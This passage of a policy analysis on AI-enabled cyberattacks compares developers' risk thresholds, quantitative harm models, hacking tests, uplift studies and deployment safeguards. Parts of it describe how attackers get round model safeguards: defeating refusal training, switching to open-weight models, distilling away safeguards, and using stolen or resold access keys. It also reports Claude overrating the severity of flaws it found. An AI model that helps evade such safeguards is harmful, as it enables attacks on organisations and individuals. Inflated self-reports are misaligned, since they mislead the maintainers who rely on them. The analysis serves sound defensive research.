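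*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also covers some smaller developers. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, refers explicitly to "unsecured or secured targets". Magic, which develops coding models, asks whether a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Most of the larger companies do not specify the attacker's skill, time and budget.

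There is also little agreement on what "hardened" means. The Frontier Model Forum reports limited consensus on what counts as a security best practice. Meta's example of a well-protected company has up-to-date patches and multi-factor authentication. The example doesn't include network monitoring, which might stop an intruder who gets past both.

### How much harm counts

Developers' definitions of severe harm also affect which attackers they worry about. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage, so it would take at least 20 attacks of that size to reach the financial threshold.

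OpenAI also requires the harm to be "instantaneous or irremediable" before it tracks a capability under the framework. Fraud against individuals builds up over months, and a government or bank might be able to reduce it as it does, so AI-run scams could fail this test even if they eventually cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework is deliberately limited to the worst outcomes, and OpenAI says its other safety measures cover many smaller harms.

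OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with laws in California and the European Union, has a much lower financial threshold. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". If a gang used AI to take $1,000 from each of two million people, the losses would total $2 billion, but it is unclear whether the thefts would count as a single incident.

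The same document divides cyber capabilities into three tiers. The lowest includes material help with known methods of attack, and one of its examples is a coordinated campaign against multiple organisations. The campaign that broke into more than 600 firewalls using common passwords would probably belong there. The tiers describe how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities, so an attack that needs only low-tier capabilities can still harm many victims.

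### The first model rated Critical

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September 2026. OpenAI says earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. As evidence for the new rating, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the user's computer when the browser opened a file. Astra also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control.

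A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against hardened targets. The tests OpenAI describes are better evidence for the first condition than for the second. They show that Astra could defeat well-made software, but an organisation also has employees, backups and perhaps a team watching for intruders.

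A targeted attacker, such as a spy, could use an exploit for a popular browser against one official, while an opportunistic thief could use it against anyone who visits a website. A threshold based on the ability to exploit hardened software therefore protects ordinary people too, because they run the same software. It protects them much less from criminals who use old flaws, because exploiting those doesn't require that ability.

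Two days after *Path to Astra* appeared, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release with stronger protections. OpenAI had already said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework* to better reflect what future models can do and where they operate.

### Nine models of cyber risk

A threshold tells a developer when to act but doesn't estimate how much harm a model would cause. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, attempts this for nine kinds of attack. It breaks the expected annual harm, R, into four factors:

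R = N · f · p · D

N is the number of attackers, f is the number of attacks each attempts per year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a successful attack. The researchers estimate each factor twice, first for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help and then for attackers with unrestricted access to an AI model of a given ability, and compare the results.

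The nine scenarios range from amateurs who send phishing emails to state agencies that spy on government and defence organisations. Two pairs of scenarios vary the size of the victim. In one, the same kind of ransomware gang attacks a small company and a large one, and in the other, a more capable group sabotages a small infrastructure site and a large one. The pairs are meant to show whether AI lets attackers attack victims that were previously too well defended.

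To estimate p, the researchers divide each attack into necessary steps, such as getting in and finding valuable files. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so

p = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

where each probability assumes that the attacker has completed the previous steps. This makes long attacks sensitive to small improvements. If an attack has ten steps and AI raises the chance of completing each from 80% to 90%, the chance of completing all ten rises from 10.7% to 34.9%.

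The models include the victim's size and type but do not separately measure how focused the attack is. The researchers infer the attacker's intent from who they are and how they attack, and the victim's defences from the kind of organisation it is. They also measure all harm in dollars and choose victims from lists of important economic sectors. As a result, none of the nine scenarios covers a stalker who reads a former partner's messages.

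### Which factor AI changes most

The table below applies the four factors to an opportunistic and a targeted scenario. For phishing, the cost and click rates come from the German university study by Czybik and colleagues, and the value of a success and the chance that a click leads to one come from Heiding and colleagues. The numbers of attackers, the phishing attackers' initial number of attempts and all the espionage figures are invented. None of the figures are the paper's own estimates.

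| Factor, without AI → with AI | Opportunistic phishing | Targeted espionage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers** | 1,000 → 1,500 (×1.5) | 20 → 20 (×1) |
| **Attempts per attacker per year** | 10,000 → 280,000 (×28) | 10 → 15 (×1.5) |
| **Chance of success per attempt** | 0.57% → 0.235% (×0.41) | 10.7% → 34.9% (×3.2) |
| **Damage per success** | $136 → $136 (×1) | $50 million → $50 million (×1) |
| **Expected annual harm** | $7.7 million → $134 million (×17) | $1.1 billion → $5.2 billion (×4.9) |

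In the phishing example, AI mainly increases the number of attempts, which more than makes up for the lower success rate. In the espionage example, AI mainly increases the chance of success, because the spies are after only a few victims and must complete many steps.

The phishing result depends on the comparison with a person who tailored each email by hand. An attacker who previously sent everyone the same message couldn't increase the number of attempts much by tailoring them. For that attacker, AI would mainly raise the chance of success, by a factor of about 1.5 to 2 in the German study. Calling a scenario "opportunistic" therefore isn't enough to predict whether AI will change the number of attempts or their chance of success.

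The espionage total hides a different problem. Ten attempts could mean one attempt against each of ten ministries or ten attempts against the same ministry, and the formula gives the same expected harm for both. For a spy who wants one ministry's files, however, a second successful break-in may add very little. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds without AI is

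1 − (1 − 0.107)^10 ≈ 68%

With AI and 15 attempts, the spy's chance of getting the ministry's files is more than 99%. AI multiplies the expected number of break-ins by 4.9 but makes the spy only about 1.5 times as likely to get the files, because the spy was already likely to get them without AI.

The paper's results don't show that any one factor matters most. AI increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, through both the number and the quality of attacks. Neither the least nor the most capable attackers consistently benefited more. The researchers regard the results as illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

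Much of the uncertainty concerns the factors that matter most for opportunists. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effects of AI on ransomware attacks against small companies, discussed their answers, and estimated again. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, partly because probabilities can't exceed 100% and quantities have no such limit. Even so, forecasts of mass attacks are likely to be less certain than forecasts of whether one attack will succeed.

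For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were sometimes more than ten times the model's. If the same bias affects the other scenarios, the paper could substantially understate the growth of high-volume attacks.

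The estimates of AI's abilities also come from hacking tests, even for steps such as deceiving an employee, because the researchers found no suitable test of social engineering. Their "state of the art" dates from October 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

### Thresholds based on probability

Jackson and colleagues argue that developers' thresholds depend too much on yes-or-no judgements about whether a model has reached them, even though the evidence is uncertain. They criticise vague terms such as "meaningful" and "significant", and think that the focus on new abilities may lead developers to overlook gradual improvements in ordinary attacks. They also object that many frameworks compare each new model with existing AI, so a series of small increases in risk could make a dangerous level seem normal.

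Their proposed alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities and how they affect one another. One node might represent a model's ability to write phishing emails, and another how many people reply. Each link has a set of probabilities, based on data where possible and expert judgement otherwise. New evidence about one quantity updates the estimates of the others. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses the same method for its nine scenarios.

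Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can find new flaws reliably. The developer gives it a test that it would pass 90% of the time if it had this ability. It might also pass 30% of the time without it, perhaps because it saw the answers in training. If the model passes, the probability that it has the ability becomes

(0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

A fixed threshold would reduce that pass to a simple "yes", whereas the network preserves the uncertainty and shows how much a second test could reduce it.

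Such a network could also include the victim's defences. In an invented example, 60% of systems are weak, 30% are ordinary and 10% are hardened. A model can break into 40% of the weak systems, 10% of the ordinary ones and 1% of the hardened ones, so an opportunist who attacks systems at random succeeds 27.1% of the time. If a new model raises the success rate against hardened systems to 10% and changes nothing else, the opportunist's success rate rises only to 28%, but an attacker who wants a particular hardened system becomes ten times as likely to succeed.

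People who disagree about a Bayesian network can identify which probability they dispute, whereas a phrase such as "significantly enhance" gives them much less to examine. The network's results are still only as good as its probabilities, and it doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable.

### What hacking tests can establish

In a capture-the-flag task, a model must break into a small, isolated system and retrieve hidden text, called the flag. Cybench, a widely used collection of 40 such tasks, measures each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench uses 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards, and tests whether a model can find, exploit or fix them.

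These tests can show that a model is able to exploit a particular kind of flaw, and they are easy to repeat, which makes them useful for comparing models. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that a model may have seen the solutions in training, and that developers give their models different tools, so their scores may not be comparable. The tests also stop being informative once models solve nearly everything. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI then built a version with 20 newer flaws, partly because it worried that the original had appeared in training data.

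Capture-the-flag tests are also limited because every task has a solution, whereas an opportunist looking for victims spends much of the time on systems that don't have the flaw. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 servers have it, and that a model always succeeds against those 20 for $5 each. Each victim costs $250 if the model also spends $5 on every other server before giving up, but only about $5.50 if it can rule out the others for a cent each. In either case, the model would get a perfect score on a test containing only vulnerable servers.

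A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model must complete several stages of an attack, such as getting into one machine and using it to reach another. It can show whether a model is able to plan, recover from mistakes and combine skills that capture-the-flag tasks test separately. But cyber ranges often have no defenders, so a model can set off alarms or try hundreds of passwords without consequences.

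Whether a test range without defenders is realistic depends on the victim, though the Frontier Model Forum treats the absence of defenders as a departure from real conditions. A small dental practice may have nobody watching its network at night, so an undefended range could represent it fairly well. A result from that range is much weaker evidence about a bank with a security team. To apply a threshold about hardened targets, an evaluator therefore needs a network where people or software respond to the attack.

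Tests on a defended network can show how often an attacker escapes detection and whether it can continue after the defenders respond, but the results apply only to defenders of similar ability. A model that gets past an inattentive team might fail against a better one. The time allowed also matters, because a model that fails in one afternoon might succeed over a month. Evaluators should report how good the defences were and how much time the attacker had, as well as whether it succeeded.

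OpenAI's tests of Astra against a hardened browser and operating system fall between these methods. The software was realistic and hard to attack, but breaking it doesn't show whether a security team would have noticed the intruder afterwards.

### What people gain from AI

A human uplift study measures how much AI helps people, which tests of the model alone don't show. Researchers compare people who have AI with people who have only other resources, such as a search engine. In one such study by RAND, an American research organisation, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but neither difference was statistically significant. The study therefore doesn't settle whether AI helps, or by how much.

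If the gains are real, they matter more to someone who attacks many victims. Working 2.2 times as fast cuts the labour needed for each victim by about 55%. Under the Pareto pattern used earlier to estimate the number of viable victims, and if labour were the only cost, this would make

2.2^1.2 ≈ 2.6

times as many people worth attacking. For the technical group, the increase would be about 1.5-fold. For a stalker or spy, it matters more whether AI makes an impossible attack possible, which a comparison of speeds can't show.

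### Two measurements

The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to define uplift that accumulates across many novices, as opposed to uplift that helps a single actor carry out a large attack. The distinction between opportunistic and targeted attackers suggests measuring these two kinds of uplift separately.

For opportunists, evaluators could measure how many victims a model compromises per dollar across a realistic mix of weak systems. Let wᵢ be the share of systems of type i, pᵢ the chance of breaking into one before giving up, and cᵢ the average cost of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Then

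victims per dollar = Σ wᵢ·pᵢ / Σ wᵢ·cᵢ

The mix should include systems that have no usable flaw, because the attacker pays for those attempts too. Evaluators could base the mix on records of how many organisations have left each known flaw unfixed. They should also let the model abandon a difficult system and try another, as real opportunists do. Meta's comparison with black-market prices is a simple version of this measurement.

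For targeted attackers, the useful quantity is the chance of eventually getting into one defended system. Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that the defenders detect it and shut the attacker out permanently. The attacker reaches attempt number n only if none of the earlier attempts ended in success or detection, which has probability (1 − q − d)^(n−1). Multiplying this by q and adding up the results for k attempts gives

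P(k) = q/(q + d) · [1 − (1 − q − d)^k]

This becomes the familiar 1 − (1 − q)^k when there is no detection. If attempts can be detected, the attacker's chance of success can never exceed q/(q + d), however many attempts they make. Magic's threshold of three months and $1 million is a similar test for a larger target.

The next table compares two invented models on both measurements, using the same mix of systems as the earlier example. Model A is cheap and good at exploiting common weaknesses, while Model B is expensive and much better at difficult attacks. Defenders of the hardened system have a 5% chance of detecting each attempt and shutting the attacker out.

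| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost per attempt** | $1 | $20 |
| **Success against weak systems (60%)** | 30% | 60% |
| **Success against ordinary systems (30%)** | 5% | 40% |
| **Success against hardened systems (10%)** | 0.1% | 5% |
| **Victims per $1,000 across the mix** | 195 | 24 |
| **Chance of entering one hardened system in 20 attempts** | 1.3% | 44% |

Model A is about eight times as useful as Model B to an opportunist, while Model B is about 35 times as useful to someone who wants that hardened system. More money barely helps the targeted attacker who uses Model A. Even after 400 attempts, which would cost the same as 20 with Model B, the chance of success is only about 2%, because the defenders will almost certainly have shut the attacker out by then. A threshold based only on hardened targets would flag Model B and miss Model A.

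The ranking for opportunists depends on how much human work remains. If each attempt takes $20 worth of a person's time, Model A compromises only about 9 victims per $1,000 and Model B about 12. Model A, the cheaper model, loses its advantage because its fee is now a small part of the cost. Evaluators who count only the models' fees could therefore rank the two in the wrong order.

The measurement for targeted attackers also has a weakness, because it assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. Suppose that a model succeeds in 10% of tests. It might have a 10% chance on every attempt against every system, in which case at least one of 20 undetected attempts would succeed 88% of the time. Or it might always succeed against one system in ten and always fail against the rest, in which case repeated attempts would add nothing. Evaluators can distinguish these cases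 only by running many attempts against each of several systems.

Detection may not end a targeted attack either. The Russian group rewrote its malware whenever a security product caught it, and continued. If half of all detections in the example fail to keep the attacker out, Model B's chance of success in 20 attempts rises from 44% to 53%. A realistic test would let the attacker try a different method after being detected.

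The defended system could also belong to an individual rather than a company. For example, evaluators could test whether a model helps someone get into a former partner's accounts, since they learn very little about that from tests on a corporate network.

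## Model safeguards and deployment controls against each attacker

When tests show that a model could help attackers, its developer can limit what the model will do, who may use it, or both. Most of these measures depend on the user's request or identity, and only a few depend on the victim, so they affect opportunistic and targeted attackers differently.

### Refusals and classifiers

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by giving it examples of good refusals and rewarding the answers that human or AI judges prefer. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this changes the model's behaviour without removing its abilities. Some users get around the training, and anyone who can retrain the model can undo it. Classifiers add a separate check. Some are language models that read each request and answer, while linear probes, which are much smaller, check the model's internal calculations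 for signs of harmful content.

Anthropic blocks two categories of cyber activity by default. "Prohibited use" covers work with almost no legitimate purpose, such as writing ransomware. "High risk dual use" covers work that defenders also do, such as exploiting a flaw to prove it is real. Both categories are defined by activity, so a spy and a thief who ask for the same exploit should get the same refusal.

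A request that names a victim can reveal more. Someone who asks for a private person's address, daily routine and new partner's name is clearly interested in that person, even if they know little about computers. But the request doesn't establish their motive, since a lawyer serving court papers might ask for the same address. A stalker also may not need to name the victim if a general question about a type of phone or account is enough.

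Opportunistic work is harder to recognise because it often looks like ordinary security testing. Criminals and security companies both scan large numbers of systems for known flaws. According to Anthropic, one attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have earned $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. The reports and the extortion could have begun with the same requests to a model.

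Attackers also make many harmful requests before they have a victim. Of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 69% used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, and only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network. Refusing to write malware can hinder both opportunistic and targeted attackers, but the AI developer may never learn which kind made the request.

Classifiers also face the problem Herley described for criminals, because their targets are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 cyber requests is malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 95 malicious ones and 1,998 innocent ones, so only about 1 flag in 22 is correct. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's generally available models "block most cyber work", and that the company is still trying to reduce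 false positives for people writing secure code.

That caution seems to work on straightforward requests. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test of 50 cyber tasks in which the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked every task at the first prompt for users without special access. Blocking all 50 is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, which is high if an attacker can keep trying.

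Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Fable or Mythos models, and that was distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic says that safeguards greatly reduce Mythos' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. But the attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, so some may simply have chosen a model that was easier to misuse.

### What a safeguard prevents if the user can switch

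A blocked request isn't necessarily a prevented crime. The benefit of a safeguard is the difference between the harm an actor would cause with the model and the harm they cause after turning to the next best one:

B = H(model available) − H(next best model)

The next best model is often an open-weight one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On longer simulated attacks, it performed only as well as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months.

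A user who switches to such a model loses some capability but meets few refusals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI.

Here is an illustration with invented amounts. A gang would cause $10 million of damage a year with the best closed model, and each eight months of progress in AI doubles the damage it can do. If its next best model is L months behind, the damage after switching is

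$10 million · 2^(−L/8)

| Next best model | Damage after switching | Benefit of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| An equally good closed model without the safeguard | $10 million | Nothing |
| An open-weight model 4 months behind | $7.1 million | $2.9 million |
| An open-weight model 7 months behind | $5.5 million | $4.5 million |
| An open-weight model 10 months behind | $4.2 million | $5.8 million |

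A developer that adds the safeguard alone may therefore prevent no damage, even though the same safeguard on every closed model would prevent $2.9 million to $4.5 million a year at the current gap. This benefit halves as the gap narrows from ten months to four.

Many opportunists don't need the best model. The German phishing study used small open-weight models, so refusals by closed models would not have affected that attack. When an attack is beyond any open-weight model, safeguards on closed models can prevent all the harm from it, but only until an open-weight model can support the attack.

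Anthropic gave a few partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If AISI's estimate of the lag is right, open-weight models would match its cyber abilities between August and November. They could take longer because, according to AISI, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps it had seen.

Distillation can shorten the delay. Meserole told the House subcommittee that training on a stronger model's answers transfers its abilities without its safeguards. If someone publishes the resulting model, attackers of every kind can use it. Preventing large-scale distillation therefore helps preserve the benefit of the original model's refusals.

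### Whether the cost of switching stops attacks

Safeguards can make some attacks unprofitable even if blocked users switch to another model, because switching adds a cost. Even a modest cost can be enough, depending on whether the attacker pays it once or for every victim.

Setting up another model is a one-off cost. If a fraudster spends $200 on it and has 10,000 potential victims, that adds 2 cents per victim. The effort of setting one up might stop someone acting on impulse, as steering locks stopped joyriders, but it is unlikely to stop a stalker who has already spent months pursuing one person.

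A weaker model can also raise the cost of each success. Suppose an attack takes $10 of human work and $1 in model fees per victim, and succeeds 10% of the time. A victim is worth attacking if the attacker could take at least $110. If an open-weight model costs 10 cents per victim but succeeds half as often, that minimum rises to $202. Under the Pareto pattern used earlier, about half of the potential victims would no longer be worth attacking.

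If no human work is involved, the threshold would be $10 with the closed model and only $2 with the open-weight one, so the attacker would have had no reason to use the closed model in the first place. This case may become more common, because open-weight models are much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder.

There isn't yet enough evidence to tell how many users give up when safeguards block them. Published cases tend to feature people who switched models or came back, since someone who closes the chat and does nothing else leaves little to investigate. Studies of physical crime usually found that only part of the prevented crime moved elsewhere, but this may not hold for AI misuse, because a blocked user can download another model.

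Developers can make it harder for banned users to switch between closed models by warning one another about them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about threats, although Meserole says companies need clearer guidance on what they can share under competition law.

### What account monitoring can detect

Monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, including requests that seem harmless individually. The most useful sign of an opportunist is probably the number and variety of victims. The criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days used nearly the same method on each. Few ordinary customers would target so many companies this way. A security company might, but it should be able to show that its clients agreed to the testing.

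Counting victims may work better than counting attack techniques. Guru and colleagues found that the number of techniques an account used was only weakly related to its risk score (r = 0.27), and that using a chat window or a coding tool made no significant difference. They didn't test the number of victims, so the opening claim is an inference. Anthropic is developing ways to detect automated attacks in which the model carries out many steps and selects the next one. Both opportunistic and targeted attackers run such attacks.

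Targeted attackers are more likely to reveal themselves by returning to the same victim. The same person's name might appear in requests over several weeks, or a new account might pursue the same target as a banned one. But persistence alone doesn't prove targeting. The Chinese-speaking group that attacked about fifty varied organisations also saved its target lists, stolen passwords and instructions between sessions so that it could resume where it had stopped.

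Linking accounts matters because a ban has little effect on someone who can open another. Suppose that each prohibited request has a 3% chance of getting through and a 10% chance of leading to a ban. By the formula used earlier for attacks on a defended system, the user's chance of ever succeeding with one account is

0.03/(0.03 + 0.10) ≈ 23%

With five accounts, the chance rises to about 73%. If the developer links the accounts and shuts the user out after two, the chance is 41%. An opportunist may not bother with a second account if another company's model is good enough, so linking accounts mainly hinders people who need this particular model.

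Monitoring is weakest against a stalker, who may ask only a few questions. Suppose that in one month 10,000 users each ask repeatedly about a particular private person, and 50 of those users are stalkers. Staff would have to read the conversations of 200 users, on average, to find each stalker, and most of those conversations would be about exes, relatives and colleagues. This would seriously intrude on many people's privacy to find a small number of stalkers.

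A developer also has to keep the data it wants to examine. Anthropic requires participants in its programme for security professionals to let it retain their data, with exceptions for some organisations.

### Verified access for defenders

Strict safeguards also get in the way of defenders. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) launched a programme in February that gives vetted users more freedom to do security work, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) added a specialised model in May. Anthropic expanded its own programme in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels:

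- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID.
- **Red Team Access** covers authorised attacks on an organisation's systems. Only organisations can apply, and they need evidence of their expertise.
- **Specialized Access** covers authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

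An impostor gains little from Defense Access, the lowest level, where the safeguards still blocked 46 of the 50 test tasks. They blocked none under Red Team Access, and the model completed 34, the same number as without safeguards. Protection against impostors therefore depends largely on the checks for Red Team Access.

By default, participants in the programme may work only on their own organisation's code, products and infrastructure, or do independent research for companies that offer bug bounties. They need separate approval to serve clients. In-house teams applying for Red Team Access must confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation is much weaker evidence than verified approval for every test. If Anthropic could verify each approval, it wouldn't need to guess the user's motive, since neither an opportunist nor a spy has the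 victim's permission.

Identity checks make each new account more expensive, which should discourage opportunists who go through many accounts. But the checks don't always work. The criminal who wanted Anthropic's unreleased model also ran an automated system that got past identity checks at exchanges and marketplaces.

Targeted attackers can have genuine credentials. A spy agency could pressure a real security company to help, and an employee with legitimate access could use it against an ex-partner. According to an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic considers whether someone could divert an applicant's access or compel the applicant to provide it. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These checks would not detect an employee with a private grudge.

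The checks can also delay or exclude legitimate defenders. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks but says high demand is causing delays. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered as a business for at least a year, have two certified testers and provide recent evidence of its work. A small water company is unlikely to have such a team, so it may have to hire one or manage with Defense Access.

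### Stolen and resold access

Vetting fails if a criminal can take over an approved user's account. According to Anthropic, a thief can sell stolen AI credentials, use them to run attacks at the owner's expense, and make the activity look like the owner's. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

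Stolen keys weaken monitoring as well as identity checks. A burst of attacks may stand out if the key belongs to a shop's customer-service chatbot, but much less if it belongs to a security company. A ban also cuts off the key's owner, while the thief can move to another stolen key.

Resellers make it even harder to know who is using a model. They may sell access through other people's accounts, so one account's activity can come from many unrelated people. Some also cheat their customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group tracked as GTG-50021 advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly gave buyers a different model, and stole their real Claude credentials to sell to other resellers. These buyers were opportunistic victims who selected themselves by responding to the offer, like people who reply to a Nigerian scam email.

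Both OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened the rules for vetted users. OpenAI announced that from June 2026, individual members using its most permissive cyber models would need a phishing-resistant sign-in method. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, these members have needed a passkey backed by a physical device since September, and anyone without one returns to standard access.

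Anthropic currently requires Defense Access keys to expire within seven days, and will stop allowing keys at that level on 15 December 2026. A thief who steals a seven-day key at a random time can use it for three and a half days on average, compared with three weeks in the ShinyHunters case. The limit helps much less if the thief controls the owner's computer. Anthropic describes malicious software that kept collecting new credentials after the old ones stopped working.

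Ordinary thieves often don't care whose key they use, but an attacker who needs a restricted model has to find one of the few people or companies with access. This makes vetted defenders more attractive victims. Anthropic reports that some groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes.

### Early access and Project Glasswing

A staged release gives defenders a model before the public gets it. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 partners that build or maintain important software, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. The company withheld Mythos Preview from the public because, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

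Fixing popular software can protect many potential victims at once. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Browsers usually update themselves, so most users get the fixes without doing anything.

Other fixes take longer to reach people. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker create a convincing fake bank website. The library's developers have fixed the flaw, but the fix doesn't automatically reach every device that uses the library.

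The Hacker News reports that Glasswing partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's scans of open-source software produced another 5,500 verified flaws by October. More than 33,000 of these were of high or critical severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times as large because only some partners answered its survey.

Critics have focused on how few flaws have been fixed. By late May, developers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number suspicious and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings by November, with only 217 marked as fixed.

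Developers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about, so dividing 217 by 37,966, which gives less than 1%, exaggerates the problem. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) has the figures for a fairer calculation. By September, about 2,500 findings had reached the software's maintainers, and the public record listed 202 as fixed, or about 8%. Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421, which would be about 17%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the public record covers only open-source projects, so it omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft fix quietly in their own products.

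Even the higher figure is low, and human labour seems to be the main reason. Some volunteer maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Claude also overestimated how serious many of the flaws were. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

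VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two (0.45%) of the 442 catalogued flaws it attributes to Anthropic. That share is no lower than the roughly 0.2% of publicly known flaws that earlier research associated with a real risk of mass attack. A low number could mean that the flaws were unimportant, or that developers fixed them before criminals noticed. It would also exclude undetected attacks, such as a spy's single use of a flaw against one ministry.

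The project has only until attackers get a comparable model. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, and in Verizon's data the median organisation took another 43 days to apply fixes for flaws that attackers were already exploiting. The total is 57 days, well within AISI's four-to-seven-month gap. But if a developer takes the full 90 days that security researchers customarily allow before publishing a flaw, the total is 133 days, slightly longer than four months. Half of organisations take longer than the median 43 days, and neither total includes the time a finding waits for somebody to check it.

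Many recorded opportunists wouldn't have noticed these fixes, because they relied on common passwords, exposed keys or flaws that already had a patch.

A targeted attacker who fails with one weakness can look for another in the same victim. Suppose a company has three flaws in common software and two in software it wrote itself, and each independently gives an attacker a 30% chance of getting in. Fixing the three common flaws stops an opportunist who relies on them, but a targeted attacker who tries every flaw still has a 51% chance of getting in, down from 83%. Custom software will stay exposed until its owners have it checked.

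Anthropic has begun helping defenders beyond the original partners. In August, its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. In October, Anthropic (2026) introduced on-site engineers and other support for operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks. It acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet "achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

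Early access can also help a victim whose software has no flaw. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

### Warnings to victims

A developer that finds a list of victims in a banned account can warn them. Anthropic says it contacted victims, authorities and other companies after it detected the ShinyHunters affiliates, but it doesn't report how many victims it reached or whether the warnings prevented further harm.

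A warning may come too late to prevent a quick theft. In one of these attacks, the criminals went from one stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. But even after a late warning, the victim can replace its passwords and tell its customers before the criminals use the data. When thieves have robbed thousands of organisations through one software provider, warning the provider first is probably the fastest way to reach the other victims.

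Spies often want to stay inside a network for months, so warning the victim can still cut their access short. The warning won't make them lose interest, so the victim should expect them to return by another route. The victim also learns from the warning that being more secure than other targets is no longer enough.

Warning an individual is more difficult. A developer may know a stalking victim's name but have no safe way to contact her. If her abuser reads her messages, a careless warning could alert him and put her in more danger. Working through a specialist support organisation might reduce that risk. Warning dissidents carries a similar risk when the attacker is their own government, which may control the phone network. These are inferences, and it isn't clear how often developers warn individuals.

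### Protecting people's likenesses

Sexual deepfakes allow a different approach because the request usually includes a picture of the victim. An image model can refuse to make a sexual image from any photograph of a real person without identifying them. This protects schoolgirls as well as celebrities, whether the user is obsessed with one girl or makes the same request about every girl in the class.

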